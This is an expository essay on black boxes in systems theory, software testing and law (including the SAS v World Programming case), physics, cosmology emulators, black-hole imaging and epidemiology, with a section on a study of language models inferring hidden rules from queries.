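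It is easier to find out which state the box is in at the end of an experiment. Moore showed that n(n − 1)/2 steps are enough for a box with n states, when its table is known and all the states are distinguishable. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student in Moscow, reduced this to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 and proved that some machines need that many. For four states, Moore's bound is six steps and Karatsuba's is four.

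### Bunge's box as a fiction

Ashby and Moore both start with a particular box and ask what its record shows. In "A General Black Box Theory", Bunge instead postulated a general relation between stimuli and responses and derived the behaviour of different boxes from it. His theory extends the S-matrix of particle physics, which relates what goes into a collision to what comes out without describing what happens in between. The response may depend on the whole course of the stimulus and need not be proportional to it. Besides the amplifying box, he worked out the behaviour of a box that transmits the stimulus perfectly and one that damps it.

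For Bunge, the black box is a "fiction" that stands for a set of concrete systems. The systems are real, but the theory keeps only what they have in common from outside. With S for the stimulus, R for the response and M for the box's way of turning one into the other, the relation in its simplest form is

R = M(S).

He distinguished three problems, depending on whether the response, the stimulus or the box is unknown. In prediction, the investigator knows the box and the stimulus and has to find the response. If the box multiplies by ten and the stimulus is 2, the response will be 20. In the inverse problem, the investigator knows the box and the response and has to find the stimulus. A response of 30 from the same box must have come from a stimulus of 3. In explanation, the investigator knows the stimuli and the responses and has to find the kind of box.

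The three problems differ in difficulty. Prediction has one answer if the box is determinate. The inverse problem can have several; for example, a box that squares its input gives 9 for both 3 and −3. Explanation, the problem Ashby's engineer faces, is the hardest, because an unlimited number of rules fit any finite set of input-output pairs. The word "explanation" also overstates the result, since an investigator who has established that a box multiplies by ten can say what kind of box it is but not how it multiplies.

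Ashby suggested that all real objects are black boxes and that people have been dealing with them all their lives. Bunge disagrees, treating blackness as a property of the theory. *Phenomenological Theories* compares black-box theories to boxes with dials on the outside. The dials correspond to external variables, which represent observable properties such as a body's size and direction of motion. The parts inside correspond to internal, hypothetical variables such as atomic weight. Thermodynamics and stimulus-response psychology are among Bunge's examples of theories that use only external variables. People praise these theories for their generality and for avoiding unobservable entities, but Bunge calls the second virtue "alleged".

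The bicycle example seems to support Bunge's view. A rider who sees that the chain has come off knows why the pedals no longer turn the wheel and what to fix first. Ashby was right that looking at the chain does not reveal the forces between the atoms, but inspecting one layer can still be useful even though there is always a further layer that nobody has inspected. Ashby's view fits the wheel and the circuit better, because knowing their parts adds nothing to a prediction of the output.

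### A finite list of transitions

Chris Fields, an independent researcher, takes Ashby's view further in *Building the Observer into the System* (2016). He defines a black box as a system about which observers can form hypotheses but can have no information beyond a finite list of observed transitions. Each transition pairs a finite string of bits the observer sent with a finite string the system returned.

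The list is finite because a physical observer has a limited supply of energy, and recording each bit uses at least kT ln 2 of it, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This definition is stricter than the usual one in two respects. The box must be black to every observer, so a box whose workings are hidden from a customer but known to its manufacturer does not qualify. The definition also excludes knowledge that did not come from observing the box. An observer who assumes a limit of four states, as in Moore's positive results, could not have learned that limit from any list of transitions. Under Fields' definition the limit is a hypothesis, and without it only Moore's negative result remains.

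Fields argues that all physical systems meet this strict test if one examines them closely enough. Someone who opens a laptop finds sealed components, which contain further components. Even a machine screw has an internal structure that explains its properties. At some point the examination stops, and whatever is left is a black box. A companion paper, *Decompositional equivalence* (Fields, 2018), describes the interior of a black box as unobservable "and hence unknowable", and cites both Ashby and Moore.

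The word "hence" is too strong for the boxes that Ashby and Moore discussed. Once the lamp has gone out by itself at step 13, the observer knows that the box is not a simple toggle, so she has learned something about the interior without seeing it. A definition that applies to all observers makes sense for Fields' purposes, which concern the foundations of quantum theory, but it does not suit bombsights well, because somebody could open them.

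### Language models as investigators

In May 2025 researchers at Princeton gave the engineer's task to large language models, which are programs trained on great quantities of text to produce more of it. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, built three types of box. The first contained a short program that turned a list of whole numbers into an answer, for example by picking out the third number. The second contained a rule for strings of letters, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs", and there were 46 such rules. The third contained an equation from economics,

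U = (Σ aᵢ xᵢʳ)^(1/r),

which gives the utility U of a basket with quantities xᵢ of various goods. The model could submit two baskets and learn which had the higher utility, and it had to work out the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

These boxes are simpler than Ashby's or Moore's in one way. Each is a fixed function, so the same query always gets the same response, and neither earlier queries nor a hidden timer can change it.

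The main experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the passive condition, the researchers gave the model between 2 and 100 randomly chosen queries with their responses. In the active condition, it started with 10 such observations and then had up to 50 rounds in which it could choose a query, test a guess or stop. For the program and the letter rule, a second version of GPT-4o scored the model's description from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the correct one. For the equation, the researchers measured the numerical error.

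Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible rule and revises it with every observation. With few observations, GPT-4o did better on programs and letter rules, possibly because it had prior knowledge of what such rules tend to look like. But it stopped improving after 10 observations, while the Bayesian methods continued to improve up to 100, so the later observations contained information that GPT-4o did not use. The gap depended significantly on the number of observations for programs (F(5,10) = 51.9), letter rules (F = 11.8) and equations (F = 8.7), with p-values of 0.002 or less.

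Choosing its own queries helped GPT-4o with all three types of box. The chosen queries may have been more informative than random ones, or the act of choosing them may have helped the model use the answers better. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a finished record of the queries and answers from active runs. It did worse with this record than when it had made the queries itself. The Bayesian methods did not consistently benefit from the chosen queries either. At least part of the improvement therefore came from forming a guess and testing it, and psychologists have found something similar in people.

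The researchers also read 20 failed attempts from the passive condition for each type of box. With programs, 17 of the 20 failures came from overcomplication, where the model read too much into the data and proposed an elaborate rule. With equations, 16 came from overlooking, where it neglected observations or settled for something vague. With the letter rules, 8 came from overcomplication, 11 came from overlooking and one fitted neither category.

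Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Geng and colleagues mostly graded descriptions of a box, though they also considered comparing its answers with those of the proposed rule. Grading descriptions raises a problem Ashby would have recognised, because two different descriptions can give the same answer to every query, as "the third number" and "the number after the second" do. A judge may therefore mark down an investigator for wording the rule differently from the original, even if the investigator has found everything that can be found from outside.

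## A computer program examined without its code

Unlike Ashby's engineer, a software tester usually has a written specification of what the program should do. Her job is to find inputs for which it does something else. Doing this without using the program's code is called black-box testing. A company that wants to build a compatible rival to another firm's program may also have to study that program by running it. In 2012 the European Union's highest court decided how far copyright allows this.

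### Setting the code aside

According to *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the introductory syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), black-box (or specification-based) techniques start from what the specification requires a program to do, "without reference to its internal structure". White-box (or structure-based) techniques start from an analysis of the program's "internal structure and processing".

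The international standard for software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, uses similar language. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the German testing company imbus, gives a definition of specification-based testing that appears to come from the standard. Under this definition, tests are based mainly on "the external inputs and outputs of the test item" rather than on the source code or the executable software. imbus' entry *white box test technique*, adapted from the same standard, describes a technique "only based on the internal structure of a component or system".

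The word "principal" seems to allow a tester to glance at the code. *Black-box testing* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, is stricter, with testers choosing their tests "using only knowledge of the functional specification". For cases in between, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 4* includes examples of grey-box techniques.

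These definitions restrict what the tester uses, but she may still be able to see the code. In the University of Ottawa's textbook glossary entry *black-box testing* (2001), however, the tester "cannot observe the internals". By that definition, a programmer could never do black-box testing on her own program, although programmers often do. They ignore the code while choosing their tests, even if they wrote every line, which is an example of black-boxing.

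One reason to ignore the code is that it changes. ISTQB points out that black-box tests are still useful after a programmer rewrites the program, provided the required behaviour stays the same. The tester can also write them before the program exists, whereas white-box tests require a design or an implementation. A tester who has just read the code may start to expect what the program does instead of what it should do.

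### A form for people aged 18 to 65

Suppose a specification says that an online form must accept whole-number ages from 18 to 65 and reject all others. The tester can divide the possible ages into three classes: 17 and under, 18 to 65, and 66 and over. She expects the program to treat all the ages in a class in the same way, so she tests one from each, such as 10, 40 and 80. ISTQB calls this equivalence partitioning. (Letters, negative numbers and an empty field would need classes of their own.)

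These three tests would miss a common mistake. A programmer who writes "more than 18" instead of "18 or more" produces a form that wrongly rejects 18-year-olds but handles 10, 40 and 80 correctly. Boundary-value analysis looks for such mistakes at the edges of the classes. In its simpler version, the tester takes each boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the next class, which gives four tests:

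| Age entered | Correct result | A mistake this test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | reject | "17 or more" |
| 18 | accept | "more than 18" |
| 65 | accept | "less than 65" |
| 66 | reject | "66 or less" |

A badly broken form that accepts only the ages 18 and 65 would still pass all four tests. ISTQB has a similar example, in which a programmer writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10" and tests at 10 and 11 do not detect the mistake. A stricter version of the technique adds the neighbour on the other side of each boundary value. For the form, this gives the eight ages 16, 17, 18, 19, 64, 65, 66 and 67. The broken form would fail the tests at 19 and 64. It would also fail the earlier test at 40, which is a good reason to use both techniques.

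### An error at 42

Now suppose the program contains these instructions, which it follows in order until one applies:

1. If the age is 42, reject it.
2. If the age is at least 18 and at most 65, accept it.
3. Otherwise, reject it.

Perhaps a programmer added the first line to see what the rejection message looked like, then forgot to delete it. The form passes the four boundary tests, the stricter set of eight and the tests at 10, 40 and 80. Equivalence partitioning assumes that if one age in a class reveals a defect, any other age in the class would too. That assumption is false here, but none of the results so far would make the tester suspect it.

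There are 48 ages from 18 to 65, so a valid age chosen at random has a 1 in 48 chance of exposing the error. The tester could try all 48. But if the form also asked for income in whole euros from 0 to 100,000, there would be 48 × 100,001 = 4,800,048 valid combinations, and the error might affect only one of them. Even trying every combination once wouldn't rule out a fault that appears only after more applications than that, just as a thousand steps could not rule out a staircase timer with a longer limit.

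Anyone who reads the code will see the line about 42. Reading code without running it is a form of static testing, which, according to ISTQB, can more easily find defects in parts of a program that rarely run. The tester could also use a tool that records which branches her tests have exercised. It would show that no test had triggered the first instruction, and she could then add one for age 42. This is white-box testing, also called glass-box or clear-box testing in *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from NIST, the American standards agency.

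Even white-box testing depends on knowing what the program should do. The organisation may have a reason to turn away 42-year-olds, so the tester can't tell from the code alone that the line is a mistake and has to compare it with the specification.

### A feature nobody wrote

The opposite problem occurs when the programmer leaves something out. Suppose the specification also says that applicants aged 60 or over must see a link to a large-print version of the form. The programmer has deleted the line about 42 but forgotten the link. The code now accepts ages from 18 to 65 and rejects the rest, and the boundary tests exercise both branches. Someone who reads only the code will find nothing wrong, because no line is faulty.

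A tester who works from the specification splits the valid ages into 18 to 59 and 60 to 65. She enters 60, looks for the link and finds it missing. Someone who read the code alongside the specification could also discover this, but the code alone does not show that the link was required.

If nobody put the link in the specification either, neither kind of test will find the omission. Decision tables can help with some such gaps. The tester lists every combination of conditions and writes down what the program should do in each case. With three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the applicant's age is valid, whether she has ticked a consent box and whether she has applied before, there are eight combinations. Somebody then has to decide what happens to a person of the right age who has applied before and ticked the box. The method becomes laborious with more conditions, since ten give 1,024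 combinations.

Testers also use tables for programs whose response depends on what happened earlier. Suppose an applicant can submit a draft and later withdraw it, but can do nothing else:

| Current state | Submit | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | becomes submitted | not allowed |
| Submitted | not allowed | becomes withdrawn |
| Withdrawn | not allowed | not allowed |

Ashby's experimenter built a table like this from her record of the box, whereas the tester writes hers from the specification before checking whether the program matches it. One test can cover both permitted changes by submitting a draft and then withdrawing it. For full coverage, she must also attempt the four forbidden changes. ISTQB recommends trying only one forbidden change per test, because one defect can hide another. For example, if the program wrongly lets her withdraw a draft, whatever she tries next will start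 from the wrong state.

### SAS Institute and World Programming

A rival who wants to reproduce a program but has no full specification can use the program's behaviour as one. This was the situation in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

SAS Institute had spent 35 years developing the SAS System, a set of programs for statistics and other data analysis. Its customers could write their own programs, called scripts, in the SAS Language. World Programming Ltd (WPL) saw a market for other software that could run these scripts. It built the World Programming System, which was meant to produce the same outputs as the SAS System from the same inputs, with a few minor exceptions.

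WPL had lawfully bought copies of a "Learning Edition" of SAS Institute's software. To use it, a buyer had to click to accept a licence that allowed only non-production purposes. SAS Institute sued, claiming that WPL had broken this licence, copied SAS Institute's manuals and thereby indirectly copied its programs. But nobody had established that WPL had seen or copied the source code, the text that programmers write. In 2010 the High Court of England and Wales sent nine questions about European law to the Court of Justice.

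Some of the High Court's questions describe black-box methods in detail. The court asked whether a licensee may run the same scripts through both programs and compare the outputs. *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (Hamburg and Born, 2021) calls this back-to-back testing. Another question concerned data in the SAS program that matched American zip codes to states. A rival might compare the data with official databases and, wherever the SAS program was wrong, make its own program give the same wrong answer. A customer may want this if their old scripts rely on that answer, although an ordinary tester would report the error as a defect.

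### What the court allowed

The 1991 European directive on computer programs protects the expression of a program but not the ideas and principles behind it. The Court of Justice held that source code and object code, the version that a computer runs, are both forms of expression. It held that what a program does, its programming language and the format of its data files are not, so copyright in the program does not cover them. The court reasoned that protecting what a program does would let its owner "monopolise ideas, to the detriment of technological progress and industrial development".

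The directive also entitles anyone with the right to use a copy of a program to "observe, study or test" how it functions, in order to work out the ideas and principles behind it. They don't need the owner's permission if they do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. The court held that a copyright owner cannot use the licence to prevent such study, and the directive voids contract terms that contradict this right. The court concluded that a lawful licensee does not infringe copyright in a program by studying it from outside and reproducing its functions without access to the source code.

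WPL's lack of access to the code helped its case, although a hidden mechanism is a disadvantage for most observers. The court warned that if a rival obtained the part of the code that deals with the language or the file format and used it to write similar elements, this could count as partial reproduction. Two companies could therefore write programs that behave identically, and only one might infringe, depending on whether each had used the original code.

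SCL's *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (2012), a legal commentary published later that month, described the decision's certainty as welcome. It predicted that some suppliers of established programs would lose out and that customers would benefit from the competition.

### The limits of the permission

The right to study a program from outside does not include a right to see its code. The judgment did not require SAS Institute to publish its source code, so the right would be of little use to a defendant who wants to read the code behind a secret risk score. The directive has separate rules for decompilation, which means translating object code back into a more readable form. It allows decompilation without the owner's permission when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. Even then, a person may decompile only the parts needed for that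 purpose, and may not use what she learns to create a program substantially similar in its expression.

Other rights, such as patents and trade secrets, can also restrict a rival, because the directive leaves them in place. The court added that the SAS Language and the file format might qualify for copyright as works in their own right, under a different directive, if they were their author's own intellectual creation. The manuals were protected. The choice, sequence and combination of many keywords or default settings in a manual can be an intellectual creation, although a single one is not. The court left it to the High Court to decide whether WPL had reproduced such a creation.

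The case then went back to Mr Justice Arnold, the judge who had referred it, according to *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd Case C-406/10* (2012) by 8 New Square, the barristers' chambers that represented WPL. 8 New Square reports that Arnold had already found in 2010 that WPL's manual infringed copyright by reproducing a substantial part of the SAS manuals. His provisional view was that WPL's use of the Learning Edition breached neither the contract nor copyright. The Court of Justice's answers broadly agreed with his provisional views, and he dismissed the other claims of infringement in the High Court of Justice's *Sas Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2013).

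The Court of Justice later held, in *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, but only as far as the correction requires. SAS Institute also sued WPL over the Learning Edition licence in the United States, where the European directive doesn't apply. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that WPL had broken the licence, which prohibited reverse engineering.

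## Mechanisms that scientists leave out on purpose

A programmer who tests her own program using only its specification ignores code that she could read. Scientists do the same with parts of nature, including parts they know a good deal about. In a passage of *Theoretical Nuclear Physics* (1952) that Meskhidze quotes, the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf borrowed the language of electrical engineering and treated the atomic nucleus as a "black-box" with N terminals, one for each channel.

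### The compound nucleus

A nucleus that absorbs an incoming particle becomes a compound nucleus, which holds the energy of the collision for a while and then breaks up. For example, a proton that enters a nucleus of copper-63 produces an excited nucleus of zinc-64. The zinc may emit a neutron and leave zinc-63, or emit a proton and a neutron and leave copper-62. A channel is one such set of fragments, each in a particular internal state and moving in a particular way relative to the others. The original proton and copper nucleus are also a channel, because the zinc can break up that way too. The channels are the terminals of the box, and each can be an entrance or an exit.

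Quantum mechanics describes the particles in each channel as a wave. Suppose a wave of unit strength comes in through channel a. Physicists write S_ab for the wave that then goes out through channel b. If A_a is the strength of the incoming wave in each channel and B_b the strength of the outgoing one, then

B_b = Σ_a S_ab A_a.

A system with three channels has nine of these numbers at each energy. They serve the same purpose as the four parameters of a two-port network. The squared magnitude of S_ab is the probability that a collision starting in channel a ends in channel b.

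Blatt and Weisskopf added that two different boxes with the same currents and voltages at their terminals are "equivalent for our purposes". Suppose two theorists disagree about the forces inside zinc-64 but calculate the same value of S_ab for every pair of channels at every energy. As with the T and the triangle, no experiment that uses only these channels can show who is right. An engineer calculating how many neutrons will come out of a copper target can use either theory, but the two are not equivalent for a physicist who studies the forces themselves.

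A compound nucleus suits this treatment because how it formed hardly matters. Once its energy has spread among its parts, Geant4, a software toolkit for simulating how particles pass through matter, describes it by its mass, charge and excitation energy. A fuller description would add its spin. Zinc-64, for example, can form when a proton enters copper-63 or when an alpha particle enters nickel-60. If the excitation energy is the same in both cases, the zinc will break up in the same ways with the same probabilities.

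Physicists can therefore calculate the two stages separately. If half the protons that reach the copper form a compound nucleus, and 60% of those nuclei emit a single neutron, then 30% of the protons lead to that result. Ashby's observer had to ask about the dog's past because she couldn't see its brain, but physicists don't need to know a nucleus's past if they know a few numbers about its present state.

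### The puck under the table

Meskhidze traces this way of working to the *Treatise on Natural Philosophy* by William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Peter Guthrie Tait. Its second edition, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell reviewed in *Thomson and Tait's Natural Philosophy* (1879), contained the first general account of what Thomson and Tait called the ignoration of co-ordinates. A co-ordinate here is any variable that helps to fix the position of a system's parts. The method applies when the system's energy depends on how fast a co-ordinate changes but not on its value.

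A puck on a frictionless table can serve as an example. A string runs from the puck through a hole in the table to a person sitting underneath, who can feel and move the string but can't see the puck. Let m be the puck's mass, r its distance from the hole and θ its angle around the hole, with primes for rates of change. Its energy of motion is

½ m r′² + ½ m r² θ′².

The angle θ does not appear, only its rate of change. Since the string pulls straight towards the hole, nothing speeds up or slows down the puck's circling in the sense that matters here, and the quantity p = m r² θ′ stays constant. Substituting it gives

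½ m r′² + p² / (2 m r²).

Now θ′ is gone too. The second term depends only on r, so the person below can treat it as stored energy, like the energy in a spring. She feels an outward pull of p²/(m r³). If m is 1 kg and p is 2 kg·m²/s, the pull is 4 newtons when the puck is 1 metre from the hole and 32 newtons when it is half a metre away.

She can find the puck's mass and the size of p by pulling and releasing the string, but she can never find out where on its circle the puck is or whether it is going clockwise. Maxwell concluded that observers in this position have "no right" to assign values to such variables and that the only scientific course is to ignore them.

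Maxwell's own illustration is a belfry in which each rope moves many pieces of silent machinery instead of one bell. The ringers can see the ropes only as far as the holes above their heads, but they can measure how much work it takes to pull the ropes into different positions and how hard the ropes tug when they move. This is enough to predict what every rope will do under any given forces. If the machinery can move in more ways than there are ropes, the ringers have to ignore the remaining co-ordinates, and Maxwell wrote that there "is no help for it". But if one of these co-ordinates affects the energy and moves periodically, vibrations will come down the ropes. The ringers will then know that something is going on above them and can no longer ignore it.

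Meskhidze reads the method as deliberately ignoring mechanisms that an investigator considers insignificant. That describes Blatt and Weisskopf well, but it doesn't fit Maxwell's ringers, who have no choice about what they ignore. Maxwell also imagined a sealed body containing another that spins rapidly on frictionless pivots. Anyone without scientific training who picked it up would think it bewitched. Maxwell's observers are closer to Ashby's engineer with her sealed box than to a physicist who decides to leave something out. The things investigators ignore aren't always insignificant, either. The puck's circling produces a pull of 32 newtons, and only its angle and direction make no difference.

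### An object or a method

Meskhidze draws a useful distinction from this history, even if Maxwell is an awkward precedent for it. She treats a black box as an object and black-boxing as something an investigator does, and she keeps the old name for the activity, "the method of ignoration", to avoid confusing the two. An investigator who faces a black box is still trying to find out which variables matter, whereas one who black-boxes a mechanism already knows this from a theory.

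She takes the justification for ignoring a mechanism from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who in 2016 gave two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that the details make no difference to the phenomenon, perhaps because the problem divides into separate modules. The pressure of a gas, for example, stays the same when two molecules swap places. The other is that the division of labour in science assigns the details to other researchers. An epidemiologist can use a measured rate of transmission and leave it to virologists to explain how the virus gets into a cell.

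Scientists can ignore more under some of these conditions than under others. Nobody needs to track the position of each gas molecule. But how the virus enters cells affects the epidemic, and if a mutation changes it, the epidemiologist's rate will be wrong. She can leave out the mechanism only as long as somebody else is studying it, or at least measuring its effects.

### Thirty-seven simulated universes

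Meskhidze applies the distinction to cosmology. Matter in the universe gathers into galaxies and groups of galaxies, and a curve called the matter power spectrum describes how strongly it clumps at different scales. The curve depends on several parameters of the universe, such as how much matter it contains. Observations rarely determine these parameters one by one, so cosmologists simulate universes with different values and see which ones resemble ours.

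The simulations follow particles as gravity pulls them together. The cosmologist Katrin Heitmann and her team used more than 16 million particles, each standing for a vast number of dark matter particles. Gravity acts between every pair, and 16 million particles form about 128 trillion pairs. One run therefore takes a lot of computation, and the statistical method that infers the parameters needs results for a great many combinations of parameter values. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five parameters would take 100,000 runs.

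Heitmann's team made do with 37 by building an emulator, a statistical model that predicts what the simulation would have produced. They first had to spread 37 runs over a space with five dimensions. They used a form of Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into slices and places one run in each slice. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the results. This method assumes that similar parameters give similar results and uses Bayesian inference to find functions that fit the runs. In its simplest form, the prediction for a new set of parameters x is a weighted sum of the curves P₁ to P₃₇ from the runs:

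P(x) ≈ w₁(x) P₁ + w₂(x) P₂ + … + w₃₇(x) P₃₇.

The weights depend on how x relates to the parameters of each run. The method also estimates its error, which tends to grow as x moves away from the runs. When the team tested the emulator on ten other model universes, it reproduced the power spectrum to within 1%. A second emulator, PkANN, uses a neural network. It covers a wider range of parameters and performs better, but training it took roughly ten times as many simulations.

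The emulator replaces the thousands of further runs that the cosmologists would otherwise need. It contains no law of gravity, and would interpolate in the same way between 37 smooth curves from a different source. Lawrence, Heitmann and others described such an emulator as an "infinitely fast black-box oracle", and the PkANN team worried that their approach might seem to abandon physical understanding.

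Meskhidze argues that neither emulator is a black box in this use. She starts from a 1966 article by the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who distinguished programs that represent a system's structure from programs that only imitate its inputs and outputs, and counted the second kind as black boxes. Meskhidze replies that scientists have a black box if they imitate a system because they don't know which processes matter, but are black-boxing if they know and prefer a quicker substitute. The cosmologists had modelled the physics in their simulations before they trained an emulator to stand in for it.

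Meskhidze's argument is convincing about the physics of the simulation, which the cosmologists know and leave out, but it less clearly covers the emulator's own working. The 37 weights of the simple formula are easy to print, but a person can't follow the many weights in PkANN's network, and knowing the law of gravity doesn't help. Meskhidze answers that the developers know which algorithm they used, presumably know how the code carries it out, and know what data they trained it on. If critics think 37 runs are too few, she wants them to show where the emulator fails. That seems fair as a rule for deciding whether to use the emulator, but it doesn't make the network's calculations any easier to follow. The cosmologists and Meskhidze may have had different mechanisms in mind when they disagreed about the word.

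Meskhidze also sees limits to what an emulator can explain. It can help cosmologists find the parameter values that led to the distribution of matter in our universe. But to learn why matter clumps under such a wide range of parameters, they have to go back to the simulations, in which gravity acts on small differences in density. She accepts that the worry about black boxes may be justified when scientists use machine learning to answer questions about causes and no such simulation exists.

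### Trust without opening the box

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) trust some methods that they call opaque. They discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world that together achieve roughly the resolution of one telescope as wide as the Earth. The network collects sparse, noisy data that are compatible with many different images, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps. This takes time. The image of the black hole M87* published in 2019 used data from 2017, and an image published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the work.

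The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán developed computational reliabilism with Nico Formanek and later with Karin Jongsma. According to this view, researchers can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without understanding how it works, because it yields trustworthy results most of the time. People trusted microscopes on similar grounds.

In one search for asteroids, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Astronomers used these to train a neural network, then ran it on the full archive and got 2,487 new candidates. They checked the candidates themselves and confirmed 1,701, or about two-thirds. This suggests that the network could be trusted only in combination with the astronomers' checks. Those checks also couldn't reveal any trails that the network had missed.

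Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for relying on an opaque method. Its developers should train it on data covering a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and track any bias their choices introduce. They should test it in a domain that scientists have already explored by other means. To go beyond that domain, they need independent methods that lead to the same result. The telescope team already applies this last test to its ordinary algorithms. It trusts the ring of light around M87* because different algorithms produce it, but it does not trust the bright spots on the ring because their positions vary between algorithms.

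Another cosmology project shows why varied training data matters. Researchers trained a machine-learning model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and it could predict a universe's overall density of matter to within 10% from a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Heitmann's emulator calls for similar caution, because its 1% accuracy measures agreement with her team's kind of simulation, and even a perfect emulator will leave out anything important that the simulation leaves out.

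### Eleven tests for Sagittarius A*

The harmful opacity that Doboszewski and Elder found concerns physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and does not involve machine learning. The simulations model hot, magnetised plasma in strong gravity. The telescope team uses them to interpret its images, but not to make them.

In 2022 the team tested the simulations against eleven facts that a correct model should reproduce. Five came from the telescope's data on the source's size and shape, four from other observations, and two concerned how much the source varies. None of the standard models passed all eleven tests. Without the two variability tests, two standard models passed in every version of the simulation. The team also tried models with less common assumptions, such as a tilted disc of gas. Six of these passed all eleven tests at first, but each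 failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

A model can fail without being opaque, but Doboszewski and Elder call these models opaque because the team cannot tell what caused the failure. The physics may be incomplete, the team may have measured or applied one of the eleven facts wrongly, or the computer may have calculated a prediction badly. The scientists wrote the equations and can inspect the code, yet they can't trace the mismatch to a particular assumption. With M87*, by contrast, a clear group of models reproduces the observations.

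The same problem can affect methods that learn from these simulations. An algorithm called PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and then produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. It isn't a neural network, and its workings are comparatively easy to follow. But for a source like Sagittarius A*, where none of the simulations is quite right, PRIMO might fill gaps in the data with the simulations' mistakes. Agreement with the older images would be weaker support than it seems, because the range of masses in PRIMO's training data comes partly from the 2019 results. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on details finer than the telescope can resolve, since no independent method can check them.

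### What a perfect oracle would leave out

Someone could accept all these conditions and still object that reliable predictions don't provide understanding. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that even an oracle that always predicted perfectly would give no scientific insight, because scientists would still ask why or how. For example, it could predict how strongly matter clumps in any universe cosmologists described to it without revealing that gravity makes slightly denser regions grow denser.

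One reply is that scientists don't need every tool to provide understanding. An astronomer who uses a network to find asteroid trails already knows why an asteroid leaves a trail and only wants to find the trails. The cosmologists Meskhidze discusses likewise get their understanding of clumping from the simulations. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon limits understanding, rather than the model's complexity itself. Wetzel and colleagues partly agree, writing that explaining a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust and that reliability is often the better goal.

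The reply works when the understanding is available somewhere else. It doesn't show that an oracle could replace the theory, and it helps little when the checks fail. The telescope team knows from external checks that its models of Sagittarius A* are unreliable in some respect. To improve them, it has to find out which part to change, and eleven pass-or-fail results don't contain that information.

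### The projector in the lecture hall

In science studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work, a black box can also form without anyone deciding to leave out a mechanism. The French sociologist Bruno Latour titled the introduction to *Science in Action* (1987) "Opening Pandora's Black Box", and the magazine Lingua Franca credited him with making the engineering term into a central concept. For Latour, a machine or a fact becomes a black box when it works so well that people consider only what goes in and what comes out. A chemist, for example, looks up and uses the mass of the electron without thinking about the experiments that established it or the arguments physicists once had about them.

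Such a box hides people and their work as well as components. Someone who lifts the bonnet of an electric car finds a battery and a motor. A sociologist studying the same car is also interested in the company that built it and the mines that supplied the lithium.

In a later essay, Latour used the example of an overhead projector. While it works, the audience looks at the picture on the wall and the lecturer thinks about the next point. Anyone could lift the cover to see the mechanism, but nobody has a reason to. Then the projector breaks down in the middle of the lecture. Repairers examine the lens and the bulb, and what had seemed to be a single object, one the audience had barely noticed, turns out to have many parts with different jobs. Each part is also a black box, since the person who fits a new bulb doesn't ask how the factory made the filament. Once the picture is back on the wall,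 the audience forgets about the projector.

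## Smoking and lung cancer: a cause known before its mechanism

In 1950 nobody knew how tobacco smoke produces lung cancer. Anyone in Latour's lecture hall could have lifted the cover of the projector to look inside, but this mechanism was unknown to everyone, rather than kept secret or left out by choice. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread through populations and what causes them, could still find out who smoked and who fell ill.

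This approach is called black-box epidemiology. The exposure is the input, the disease is the output, and the biological path between them is unknown. *Susser Discusses "Ecologism" as New Paradigm*, a 1995 news report in EpiMonitor, describes it as linking exposure to outcome by probability, without having to explain the steps in between. Unlike Ashby's engineer, who could choose which levers to pull, epidemiologists can't make people smoke for thirty years, so they have to use whatever records exist of patients' lives.

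### Starting from the patients

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained some of the increase. The two main suspected causes of the rest were smoking and air pollution from cars, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study. Such a study starts from the output, a disease, and compares the past of people who have it with that of similar people who don't. Twenty London hospitals notified the researchers of cancer patients, and almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed them. For each patient with lung cancer, the almoner also had to interview a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, usually in the same hospital at about the same time. A smoker was anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette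 a day for a year.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 |
| Women with lung cancer | 41 | 19 |
| Women without cancer | 28 | 32 |

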